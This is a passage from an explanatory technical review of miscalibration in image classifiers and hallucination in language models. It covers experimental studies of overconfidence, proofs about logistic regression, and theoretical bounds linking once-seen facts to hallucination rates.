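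Carrell and colleagues found the same pattern in several other designs and summarized it in two observations. Networks are nearly always well calibrated on their own training data. Their calibration on new data then worsens by no more than their error rate does:

|test ECE − training ECE| ≤ |test error − training error|

For example, if a network is wrong on 2% of its training pictures and 12% of new ones, its test ECE should be at most about 0.10. This pattern was observed in experiments, not proved, and the researchers note that it does not always hold. The experiments also did not add altered copies of the training pictures, a common practice that makes memorizing harder.

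The regularity helps explain an exception in the results of Guo and colleagues. Their 152-layer ResNet for house numbers was deeper than their ResNet for CIFAR-100, but its ECE was only 0.004. It had trained on about 600,000 pictures of an easy subject and misclassified fewer than 2% of new ones, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by less than two percentage points. On this evidence, capacity produces overconfidence when a network fits its training data much better than new data, which large networks do not always do.

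### Size sweeps with the training held fixed

A cleaner test of size came in 2026. Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026), in *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, trained 90 networks on CIFAR-100 and varied only their width. Depth, weight decay, picture alterations and the number of passes (200) were the same for every network in a family, and each size had five random starts. One family was a plain convolutional network:

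| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 21,936 | 41.71% | 0.013 |
| 80,348 | 56.73% | 0.037 |
| 306,900 | 66.49% | 0.073 |
| 1,198,916 | 71.81% | 0.110 |
| 2,676,148 | 73.82% | 0.102 |
| 4,738,596 | 75.32% | 0.082 |

Up to 1.2 million parameters, the results agree with those of Guo and colleagues. The smallest network, the only one with fewer parameters than training pictures, is the best calibrated, although it is wrong more often than right. Beyond 1.2 million parameters, however, the ECE falls while accuracy continues to rise. The simple version of the capacity explanation, in which every increase in size adds overconfidence, does not predict this fall. Alnemari and colleagues compare it to "double descent", in which test error rises and then falls again as networks grow.

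The other family was MobileNetV2, a design meant for phones and similar devices, and its ECE rose from 0.016 to 0.072 as the network grew. The last increase in size, from 9.0 to 19.8 million parameters, is the clearest case of capacity affecting calibration alone. It raised the ECE from 0.059 to 0.072, while accuracy barely changed, from 70.01% to 70.15%. But the number of parameters doesn't determine the ECE by itself. At around 2.5 million parameters, the plain network had an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.053 for MobileNetV2.

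The sweep also shows that too little capacity causes errors. In its five weakest classes, the smallest plain network recognised about 10% of the pictures, compared with 53% for the largest. Of the pictures that at least one of these two networks misclassified, 35% were misclassified by both. Combined with the networks' accuracies, this means that the largest network correctly classified roughly 63% of the pictures that the smallest one missed. About 87% of the largest network's errors were on pictures that the smallest had also missed, so having more than 200 times as many parameters did not fix those errors.

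This design does not completely isolate the effect of capacity. A larger network usually fits its training set sooner, so 200 passes probably left more time for the wide networks' confidence to rise after they had learned the labels. Stopping each network at the same training loss would separate the effect of this extra time from that of capacity.

Another way to hold the training fixed is to compare different depths within one network. Mofakhami, Bayat and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models*, studied networks with an exit after every layer, meaning a small classifier that can give an answer before the picture has passed through the remaining layers. Exits save computation on easy pictures, but only if the early answers have reliable confidence. The researchers trained all the exits together, on the same pictures and in the same run. An eight-layer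 network called MSDNet gave these results on CIFAR-100:

| Exit | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.08% | 0.062 |
| Second | 66.59% | 0.083 |
| Third | 69.24% | 0.089 |
| Fourth | 71.67% | 0.091 |
| Fifth | 73.01% | 0.107 |
| Sixth | 74.17% | 0.102 |
| Seventh | 74.68% | 0.119 |
| Eighth | 74.92% | 0.139 |

The deeper exits are more accurate and more overconfident. Over the last three layers, accuracy rises by less than 2 points while the ECE grows by nearly a third. Data, training length and weight decay cannot explain these changes, because they are the same for every exit. However, the exits also share parameters, so they are not eight independent networks, and each early layer has to work for every exit that follows it.

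In a four-layer version of the network, the fourth exit had an accuracy of 71.40% and an ECE of 0.117. The fourth exit of the eight-layer version was about equally accurate but had a lower ECE of 0.091. Something besides the number of layers before an exit therefore affects its calibration.

Mofakhami and colleagues report an even steeper rise in ECE for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, from 0.051 at the first exit to 0.299 at the twelfth. The last figure is hard to interpret because the twelfth exit was wrong on only 20.75% of the pictures, and overconfidence alone cannot push the ECE above the error rate.

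### One overconfident network among six

Comparisons between different designs are less controlled, and one appears to be evidence against the capacity explanation. Ju, Bibaut and van der Laan (2017), in *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained six networks on CIFAR-10: a 16-layer VGG network, four ResNets with 32 to 110 layers, and a Network-in-Network, which places small networks inside its convolutional layers. The Network-in-Network was the least accurate, at 86.77%, and the only one that seemed highly confident. It gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.9999 on three of five sample pictures, while VGG and the 32-layer ResNet gave the correct label about 0.23 on all five.

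Ju and colleagues did not attribute this to overfitting. The Network-in-Network had a training loss of 0.131, compared with 0.022 for VGG, so it fitted its training data less closely, yet it appeared far more confident. When they added it to an average of the other networks' probabilities, accuracy fell from 94.55% to 89.74%.

However, the low confidence of the other networks is probably a calculation error. Their probabilities on the sample pictures were almost identical, at 0.230 to 0.232, which is odd for two unrelated designs. Applying softmax twice would produce these values. After one softmax, a fully confident network assigns a probability of 1 to one class and 0 to the other nine. A second softmax turns that 1 into e / (e + 9), or about 0.232, which is the highest value a second softmax can give.

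The published test losses suggest that VGG and the ResNets were probably very confident too. If a network is certain of every answer, the double softmax gives a loss of 1.461 for each right answer and 2.461 for each wrong one, so the average is 1.461 plus the error rate. That comes to 1.521 for the 110-layer ResNet and 1.570 for VGG, close to the reported losses of 1.524 and 1.565. If these networks were very confident, the comparison gives no reason to think that overfitting and overconfidence are unrelated. Even with correct probabilities, it would provide little evidence about capacity, because the six networks differ in design and training method as well as size.

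### Newer and larger networks

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) give better evidence that size alone does not explain confident mistakes. They tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate on ImageNet and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, even without temperature scaling. The best were vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolutional layers.

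Within most families, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE. In one pair of vision transformers, the larger network had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller. In BiT, a family based on the ResNet, increasing the size from 25.5 million to 936.5 million parameters reduced the error rate by 8 percentage points and raised the ECE by 0.009. These increases in ECE are much smaller than those in the CIFAR-100 experiments. They also depend on how calibration is measured, because the researchers found that changing the number of bins could change whether more accurate BiT networks appeared better or worse calibrated. On blurred and otherwise distorted pictures, the larger networks in most families were better calibrated.

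Size could not explain the differences in calibration between families of networks. At any given accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT networks, and changing the size of a BiT network would not close that gap. The amount of pretraining data (pictures used for a first round of training before the network learns the final task) did not explain the gap either. The smallest BiT network had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 after pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures, respectively. This result does not necessarily conflict with those of Carrell and colleagues, because every BiT network was then trained on the same ImageNet pictures and could have memorized them.

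Longer pretraining did make a difference. In one larger BiT network, it cut the error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% and raised the ECE from 0.019 to 0.028, with no change in size. Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture accounts for much of the remaining difference between model families. They infer this partly by ruling out other explanations, because the families also differ in their pretraining data, their labels and sometimes their training objective.

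One family in the study, a version of EfficientNet, was underconfident. It was also the only one trained with label smoothing, which replaces the 1 in each training label with a slightly lower number, such as 0.9, and spreads the rest over the other classes. The loss is then lowest when the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, so a network with enough capacity to match its targets perfectly will give 90% confidence on its training examples, not 100%.

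Underconfidence has since become more common. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image classifiers tend to be underconfident on pictures like those they trained on. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet pictures but had an ECE of 0.094, higher than the 0.055 that Guo and colleagues measured for a 152-layer ResNet in 2017. The higher ECE does not show that overconfidence has grown, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction.

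## Proofs about why classifiers are too confident

Changing the size of a deep network also changes how it learns, so experiments on these networks rarely isolate one cause of overconfidence. Mathematicians can calculate how overconfident a simpler classifier, logistic regression, will be. The last layer of most neural networks does the same computation on the features that earlier layers extract, so proofs about logistic regression are partly relevant to large networks.

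With two classes, logistic regression learns one weight for each of the d numbers that describe an input x. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score, w·x. The probability of the first class is then:

σ(w·x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·x))

With two classes, softmax converts the score, which is the gap between the two logits, into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2.2 gives 90%. The answer depends only on whether the score is positive, so the direction of the weight vector w determines every answer, including the wrong ones. The length of w, ‖w‖, doesn't change any answer but largely determines how confident the classifier is.

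### Weights that never stop growing

Training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Doubling these weights doubles every score, which raises the classifier's confidence in each correct answer and so lowers the cross-entropy loss. Therefore, no finite weights minimize the loss.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens when gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, runs on such data. After t steps the weights are approximately:

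w(t) ≈ ŵ × ln t

Here ŵ points in the direction that leaves the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The weight vector's direction converges, but its length keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, t. The nearest examples have a score of about ln t, so the wrong class has a probability of roughly 1/t. After a million steps, confidence on even these examples is around 99.9999%.

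The direction of the weight vector can keep improving after the training error reaches zero. This may make the answers on new inputs more accurate, while the vector's growing length makes the loss on them worse. Guo and colleagues saw this combination of higher accuracy and higher loss in their 110-layer ResNet. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result on direction to linear networks of any depth, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them.

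Data are almost always separable when inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, but they can be separable with fewer. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found that random inputs with very noisy labels were separable up to about 2.4 examples per dimension. Below that threshold, the predictions an unregularized classifier made with 75% confidence were correct only 50% of the time. As the weights grow, only inputs very close to the boundary get intermediate probabilities, and the true odds there are even on average. Nearly all other inputs get a probability close to 0 or 1, however noisy their labels are.

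The problem does not show up in the training data. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) compares training and test scores for a classifier with the widest possible margin. Test scores for each class followed a bell curve, and the tail that crossed the decision boundary produced errors. Training scores followed the same curve, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin was exactly on it. This pattern appeared in simulated data and in features from cells, photographs and film reviews. Under the paper's theory, calibration also improves as the number of examples per dimension rises. In simulations, it got worse as one class became rarer.

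### Same parameters, different stopping times

When training data are separable, a classifier's confidence can grow without limit, but the training procedure determines how much it grows. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved this for noisy labels generated by a logistic model. They measured calibration error as the average squared difference between the classifier's probability and the true one. As the number of examples grows, this error approaches zero if gradient descent stops at the right step, but stays above a fixed positive value if gradient descent runs forever.

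Both cases have the same number of parameters and the same data, so excess capacity is not sufficient for overconfidence. The proof doesn't give a practical recipe, because the right stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in real problems. Someone training a classifier would have to estimate the stopping time, for example by watching the loss on held-out examples.

Stopping training early can also improve accuracy. For one class of problems, Wu and colleagues proved that any classifier that fits every noisy training label needs exponentially many examples to get close to the lowest possible error rate, while an early-stopped one needs only polynomially many. In their illustration, with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions, both test loss and test error rose once the classifier began to fit all its training labels, so training it further made it less accurate as well as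 overconfident.

They also compared early stopping with weight decay. At matching settings, the two methods' weight vectors differ by at most 45 degrees in direction and by a factor of at most about 3.4 in length. This helps explain why stronger weight decay improved calibration in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

Overconfidence in deep networks also depends on the training procedure. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) tracked calibration throughout training and found that Muon, an alternative to ordinary gradient descent, produced unusually large margins on the training examples. The networks had an expected calibration error close to zero on their training data but were severely overconfident on test data.

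### Overconfidence without excess parameters

All of this concerns classifiers that can fit every training label. Bai and colleagues asked what happens when they can't, and proved that logistic regression is overconfident even under conditions that seem ideal. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- Each input consists of d independent random numbers from a standard bell curve (a Gaussian distribution).
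- A logistic model with true weights w* generates the labels, so the classifier has exactly the right form.
- Training minimizes the logistic loss completely, with no regularization.
- The dimension d and the number of examples n grow together, with d/n approaching a fixed value κ that is small enough.

Let ŵ now stand for the learned weights. The gap at confidence p is the difference between the stated probability and the true one:

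gap(p) = p − P(Y = 1 | σ(ŵ·x) = p)

In this limit, the gap is positive for every p between 0.5 and 1. For small κ, it is approximately C_p × d/n, where C_p is a positive constant that depends on the confidence level, so doubling the number of examples roughly halves the overconfidence.

Classical statistics leads to a different result because it keeps d fixed while n grows. Random variation between training sets then outweighs the systematic part of the gap, so the classifier is about equally likely to be overconfident or underconfident at a given level. Bai and colleagues argue that letting d grow with n is more realistic for modern data.

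### A weight vector that is too long and slightly tilted

The proof starts from an exact formula for the gap. If θ is the angle between the learned and true weights, then:

gap(p) = p − average over Z of σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ × ‖w*‖ × Z )

Here σ⁻¹(p) is the score that corresponds to confidence p, and Z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The first part of the sum converts the learned score into the average true score. It shrinks the score if the learned vector is too long (‖ŵ‖ greater than ‖w*‖) or is tilted away from w* (cos θ below 1). The second part accounts for the range of true scores among inputs with the same learned score, which arises because a tilted vector misses some of what determines the label.

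Suppose, for example, that the true weights have length 2, the learned weights have length 2.2, and the angle between them is about 11.5 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.98. A predicted probability of 90% corresponds to a learned score of 2.197. Multiplying this score by 2/2.2 and by 0.98 gives an average true score of 1.958, which corresponds to a probability of 87.6%. Averaging the probability over the spread of true scores lowers it to 87.0%, because the logistic curve flattens at high scores, so a score above the average adds less probability than a score equally far below it removes. The table shows the effects of the extra length and the tilt separately.

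| Learned weights | True rate at a stated 90% |
|---|---|
| Correct | 90.0% |
| Too long, correct direction | 88.1% |
| Correct length, tilted | 89.0% |
| Too long and tilted | 87.0% |

Errors and overconfidence can have largely separate causes. In this example, even the true weights would give the wrong answer on about 22% of inputs, because the labels are noisy. The tilt raises this to about 23%, and the extra length adds no errors. A perfect classifier would therefore also make almost every confident error in this example, though with slightly less confidence.

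Both faults come from learning with a finite sample. Each weight fits a little of the chance pattern in the training labels. Across d weights, these small deviations add up to a component perpendicular to the true vector, which lengthens and tilts the learned vector. In logistic regression, training also stretches the component along the true vector. All these effects shrink with more examples (n) and grow with more dimensions (d), which is why the gap depends on d/n.

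This is a learning limit, not a shortage of capacity, since the classifier has exactly the right form.

Because the scores are wrong mainly in scale, a single correction factor can remove nearly all of the error. In the invented example, dividing every score by about 1.16 turns the stated 90% into 87% and nearly corrects the other confidence levels too. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, proved a general version of this result for Platt scaling, which learns a multiplier and an offset for the scores from held-out examples. Temperature scaling is the same method without the offset.

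Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a large held-out set and labels generated by a probit curve, which has almost the same shape as the logistic one. Under these conditions, Platt scaling restores calibration, and no other correction based on the score alone gives probabilities closer to the true ones. The correction depends on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. The larger the angle, the more the confidence has to shrink, and at a right angle the corrected classifier would give every input the same probability.

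### Simulations, photographs and an exception

Bai and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data with 100 dimensions. With 2,000 examples, logistic regression was overconfident at every confidence level. As they reduced the number of examples from 10,000 to 400, the overconfidence grew. The measured curves were almost identical to the theoretical ones, even though the theorem describes a limit in which the numbers of examples and dimensions are infinite.

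They also trained logistic regression on the pixels of 25,000 training photographs, each with 3,072 values, from the first five classes of CIFAR-10. A linear classifier is a poor model of what separates cats from birds, and that alone might cause miscalibration. To rule this out, the researchers used the first classifier's probabilities to draw random new labels for all the pictures, then trained a second classifier on those labels. Because the new labels were drawn from a logistic model, the second classifier's model was correct by construction.

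Both classifiers were overconfident, and the one with the correct model was more overconfident. Repeating the test with all ten classes gave the same result, with a test accuracy of 40% on the true labels. These tests are further from the theorem's ideal conditions than the simulations are, because a five-class model has 15,360 weights (3,072 per class) and fewer than two examples per weight. But the training loss stayed well above zero, so the classifiers had not memorized their labels.

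Overconfidence does not follow from every model of this kind. In a more general theorem, Bai and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with other curves that turn scores into probabilities, and matched the loss to each one. If the curve flattens as scores rise from zero, as the logistic curve does, the classifier is overconfident at every level. They then constructed a curve that steepens at first:

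σ(z) = 1/2 + (z − sin z) / 4π, for z between −2π and 2π

The probability is 0 below that range and 1 above it. With this curve and true weights of length 1, the classifier is underconfident only at confidence levels between 50% and about 51.1%. It cannot be underconfident at every level, because a curve that never exceeds 1 must eventually flatten out. The exception matters mainly because it shows that overconfidence depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the shortage of data.

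### What the theorem implies about capacity

The theorem shows that a classifier can be overconfident without having more parameters than examples and without memorizing anything. The number of parameters still matters, because overconfidence grows with d/n, the ratio of parameters to examples. With a fixed number of examples, doubling d roughly doubles the overconfidence as long as the ratio stays small.

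The theorem also does not show that capacity is harmless in deep networks. A ResNet-18 summarizes each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in 512 features. If the features were fixed in advance, the last layer would have nearly 100 examples per feature, and the theorem would suggest a small gap. But the network learns its features from the same pictures. Once it classifies all of them correctly, the features make the training data separable, and scaling up the last layer's weights always lowers the loss. Capacity in the earlier layers can therefore cause overconfidence that an analysis of the last layer alone would miss.

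The theorem also covers only training without regularization. In their linear model, Clarté and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty on large weights turns overconfidence into underconfidence, so at some intermediate strength confidence matches accuracy well. *LiST* (2026) describes the same shift in neural networks when researchers limit how sharply the outputs can change with the input. A strict limit keeps the logits small and the network underconfident, and loosening it lets the network become overconfident.

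People often choose the strength of the penalty to minimize errors on held-out data. Clarté and colleagues compared this with choosing it to minimize the loss on held-out data. The two methods gave almost the same test error, but minimizing the loss gave a less overconfident classifier in most of the cases they examined.

They also calculated the probabilities of an ideal Bayesian classifier, which averages over all the weight vectors that could have produced the data instead of using just one. It is perfectly calibrated at any ratio of n to d. With ten examples per dimension and moderate noise, it was wrong on 17.3% of inputs, and unregularized logistic regression, which was overconfident, was wrong on 17.4%. The true weights would have been wrong on 14.8%. The shortage of data therefore caused extra errors in both classifiers, but it made only logistic regression overconfident, because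 logistic regression uses a single estimate of the weights as if it were certain. The ideal classifier requires knowing how the labels were generated, so it is a benchmark rather than a practical replacement.

Real data also rarely come from a logistic model. When Clarté and colleagues generated labels from a probit curve and fitted a logistic one, the gap at 75% confidence levelled off with more examples at about 0.0011, or a tenth of a percentage point. This gap is negligible, but it shows that the d/n rule holds only if the model has the right form.

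### More parameters for the same inputs

Logistic regression has one weight per input dimension, so the theorem does not show whether extra parameters or more complicated inputs cause the overconfidence. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) separates the two with a random features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns. The researchers could widen this network while keeping two examples per input dimension.

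With almost no regularization, overconfidence rose as the network grew and peaked at the size where it could just fit all the training labels. At the peak, a predicted probability of 75% again corresponded to a true rate of 50%. Beyond that size, larger networks were better calibrated. This improvement must depend on the slight regularization, because without it the weights would grow without limit at every size past the peak. Alnemari and colleagues later measured a similar rise and fall in overconfidence in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100.

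Choosing the penalty to minimize errors removed the peak in the error rate but not the peak in overconfidence. Choosing it to minimize the loss gave better calibration, and the classifier went from overconfident to underconfident as the network grew. Temperature scaling removed the peak in overconfidence and left a gap of around 0.1 percentage points between confidence and accuracy at 75% confidence. Choosing the penalty for accuracy and then applying temperature scaling gave the lowest error rate of the practical methods and very good calibration.

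In this model, adding parameters can increase or reduce overconfidence, depending on the size of the network and how training restrains its weights. The model is closer to deep learning than the one in Bai and colleagues' theorem, but it still assumes Gaussian inputs and a first layer that never learns. Clarté and colleagues call the lack of feature learning a limitation, since much of the performance of deep networks comes from learning features.

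## Proofs about errors that more capacity cannot remove

The theorems about logistic regression explain why a classifier is too confident. Another group of proofs explains why language models make errors called hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. These proofs apply to base models, the language models that pretraining produces. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents.

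*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved that a calibrated base model must make up certain kinds of facts, even if it has learned only from true statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to other kinds of error and to models that can answer "I don't know". A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

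### From judging statements to generating them

The 2025 proof links generating valid statements to judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates only valid statements, in the proportions found in its training text, must in effect separate them from errors. If no one can learn that separation from the training data, the model will generate errors.

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text contains only valid statements, and p(x) is the probability of statement x in that text. The model generates x with probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to statements in E.

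The judging task is called Is-It-Valid. Half of its test statements come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The language model serves as the judge: a statement counts as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The share of test statements misjudged in this way is err_iiv. For any base model:

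err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If A is the set of statements that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then:

δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|

This compares how often the model generates statements in A with how often they occur in the training text. It is narrower than the match between confidence and accuracy because it checks only one threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining should make δ small. If δ were not zero, a sufficiently flexible model could reduce its cross-entropy loss by multiplying the probabilities of everything in A by some factor and rescaling all probabilities to sum to 1.

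An invented example shows how the terms work. A town has 1,000 people, and its records mention each of them equally often. A statement pairs a person with one of 365 dates, so 1,000 statements are valid and 364,000 are errors. The training text contains the birthdays of only 800 people. Three models know those 800 birthdays but treat the other 200 people differently:

| Treatment of the 200 unknown people | Confidence in the date given | Error rate | δ | Minimum error rate from the bound |
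|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all dates | 0.27% | 19.9% | 0 | 19.7% |
| Picks one date at random and always gives it | 100% | About 19.9% | About 0.2 | None |
| Never mentions them | No date given | 0% | 0.2 | None |

The model that spreads its probability gives each unknown date a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000. Used as a classifier, it rejects every error but also the 200 valid statements that were not in its training data. Valid statements make up half the test, so it misclassifies 10% of the test. Doubling that and subtracting 1/364 gives 19.7%.

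The general proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's weight in the test. If the judge rejects a valid statement, the model generates that statement with a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model generates statements at or below this threshold about as often as they occur in the training text. Because each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, the valid ones together make up at most |V|/|E| of the total, and the rest is the probability of generating errors.

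### Facts that follow no pattern

The bound is most useful for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, where knowing the answer to one question doesn't help answer another. Birthdays are their main example. Kalai and Vempala contrast these with systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule even if it has never seen them. They see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts.

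For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate depends on the once-seen share, sr. This is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get about 20% or more of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum is lower for smaller collections. With δ = 0, the formula gives 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million.

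The errors concern people whose birthdays the model never saw, since it may have memorized the birthdays it saw once. The once-seen share is an estimate of how common these unseen people are, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If the training examples arrive in random order, the last one concerns a new person exactly when that person appears only once in the whole set. Each example is equally likely to be last, so the chance that the last one concerns a new person equals the once-seen share. The next example after training has nearly the same chance of concerning someone new.

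Country capitals appear so often in training data that almost none are seen only once, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models rarely get them wrong. By contrast, Kalai and Vempala consider posts about what someone ate for lunch, where and why. If half of these facts appear only once, a calibrated model can be expected to invent about half of the lunches it describes.

### Why the number of parameters does not matter

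The theorem covers any learning algorithm, because the birthday of a person who is absent from the training data cannot influence the trained model. Kalai and colleagues therefore treat that birthday as if it were drawn at random after training.

Suppose the model, when asked to classify dates as true or false, accepts k of the 365 dates for this person. It rejects the true date with probability 1 − k/365, and on average it accepts a fraction k/365 of the false ones. True and false dates have equal weight in the test, so the model is wrong half the time, whatever k is. The bound doubles this rate, which gives an error rate close to the full share of unseen facts.

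This argument holds regardless of the number of parameters, the architecture or the length of training. A larger network could store more birthdays, but not those missing from its data. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses evenly among the possible answers to the rest. Its error rate is barely above the share of facts seen only once in training, so a better proof could not raise the minimum error rate much.

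### Errors that more capacity can remove

Capacity does matter in another category of error, which Kalai and colleagues call poor models. In some of these cases, no setting of the parameters gives the right answers, as when a classifier that can only draw straight lines has to separate the inside of a circle from the outside. In others, a good setting exists but training did not find it.

For the failure of a whole family of models, the researchers define opt(G) as the lowest misjudgement rate that any model in the family can achieve. When each question has exactly one correct answer among C choices, and "I don't know" is not allowed:

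err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

This version has no calibration term. The researchers illustrate it with a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two words. The model must complete two equally common sentences, "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", with either "her mind" or "his mind".

The trigram model uses only the words "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her" the same probability, q, each time. Its error rate is 1 − q on the first sentence and q on the second. These average to one half for any q, so more training text would not reduce the error. The formula gives the same result, with C = 2 and opt(G) = 1/2.

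A model that uses the eight preceding words can distinguish the sentences and avoid the error. But if it only extends the trigram method, the data it needs grow exponentially with the length of the context. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 100 million possible two-word contexts and 10³² possible eight-word ones. Almost none of the longer contexts would occur in any training text. The longer model has the capacity to represent the rule, but unless it can generalize across contexts, it won't have enough data to learn it.

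It is often unclear which kind of poor model caused a real error. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered two or three, although there is only one. The network receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A shortage of parameters alone therefore does not explain V3's mistake, but the comparison does not show whether V3 was unable to count letters in one step or had not learned to.

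Invented book and article references may be another case where capacity matters. Most publications appear many times in the training data, for example in catalogues and on their authors' websites, so the share that appears only once should be low. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause, because the same parameters have to store so much other information. The revised version of their paper also attributes these errors to poor models, and notes that a database of titles compiled from the training data would be more reliable.

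### How the categories fit the three explanations

Kalai and colleagues also discuss distribution shift, where a prompt differs substantially from the training data. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. A model that has mostly seen comparisons with a real difference may give the wrong answer. They add that base models may repeat falsehoods from their training text. The categories correspond to the explanations of confident errors as follows:

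| Source of the error | Matching explanation | Effect of a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary fact missing from the data | Learning limit | None on the minimum error rate |
| Model family cannot express the answer | Too little capacity | Helps if it lets the model express the answer |
| Capable model, badly fitted | Learning limit | Uncertain, since capacity was already sufficient |
| Distribution shift | Distance from the training data | Not settled by the proofs |
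| False statements in the training data | Learning limit | Does not correct the data |

Arbitrary facts also pose a similar problem to look-alike classes such as the two terrier breeds, because a true statement about an unknown person's birthday looks just like the 364 false ones. But one reliable record is enough to establish the birthday, which isn't the case for the breed of a terrier in an unclear photograph.

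Other questions are hard because they take too much computation to answer. An encrypted message has a correct decoding, and the rule for decoding it is known, but without the key no practical amount of computation will find the answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that if the training text always answers such questions, a calibrated model that cannot break the encryption must give wrong answers to nearly all of them.

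### A test with controlled training data

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between once-seen facts, miscalibration and hallucination. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of records that appeared only once by changing how often records were repeated. Each model then generated 10,000 records.

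As the once-seen share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could be lower than the once-seen share without violating the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Models that used more of the preceding text memorized more and hallucinated less, so capacity affected the hallucination rate even though it does not appear in the bound.

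The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with once-seen shares between 15.5% and 99.8%. Lower shares again led to less hallucination. They also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a few training examples. With a once-seen share of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination in the smaller T5 by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for specific facts stayed about the same, while that of a model trained normally kept improving.

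Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The size of the effects also varied with the type and capacity of the model, so Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of change, not as a formula for hallucination rates. They used simple, artificial facts and models that are tiny by current standards.

### Objections and limits

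Several writers have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. One could build a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, similarly argues that no model of any size can answer every question correctly, but a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Further training of a base model can encourage abstention, although common grading methods reward guessing.

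Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause of hallucination. They prove that, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, any model that generates statements outside its training data will almost certainly generate some false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. The probability is at least 1 − K/|U|, where K is the largest possible number of true statements and |U| is the number of unseen statements. A model that spreads its probability widely will mostly generate false statements, because true ones are rare, while one that concentrates on a few unseen statements has no way of choosing the true ones. Giving up calibration therefore prevents hallucination only if the model never generates anything new.

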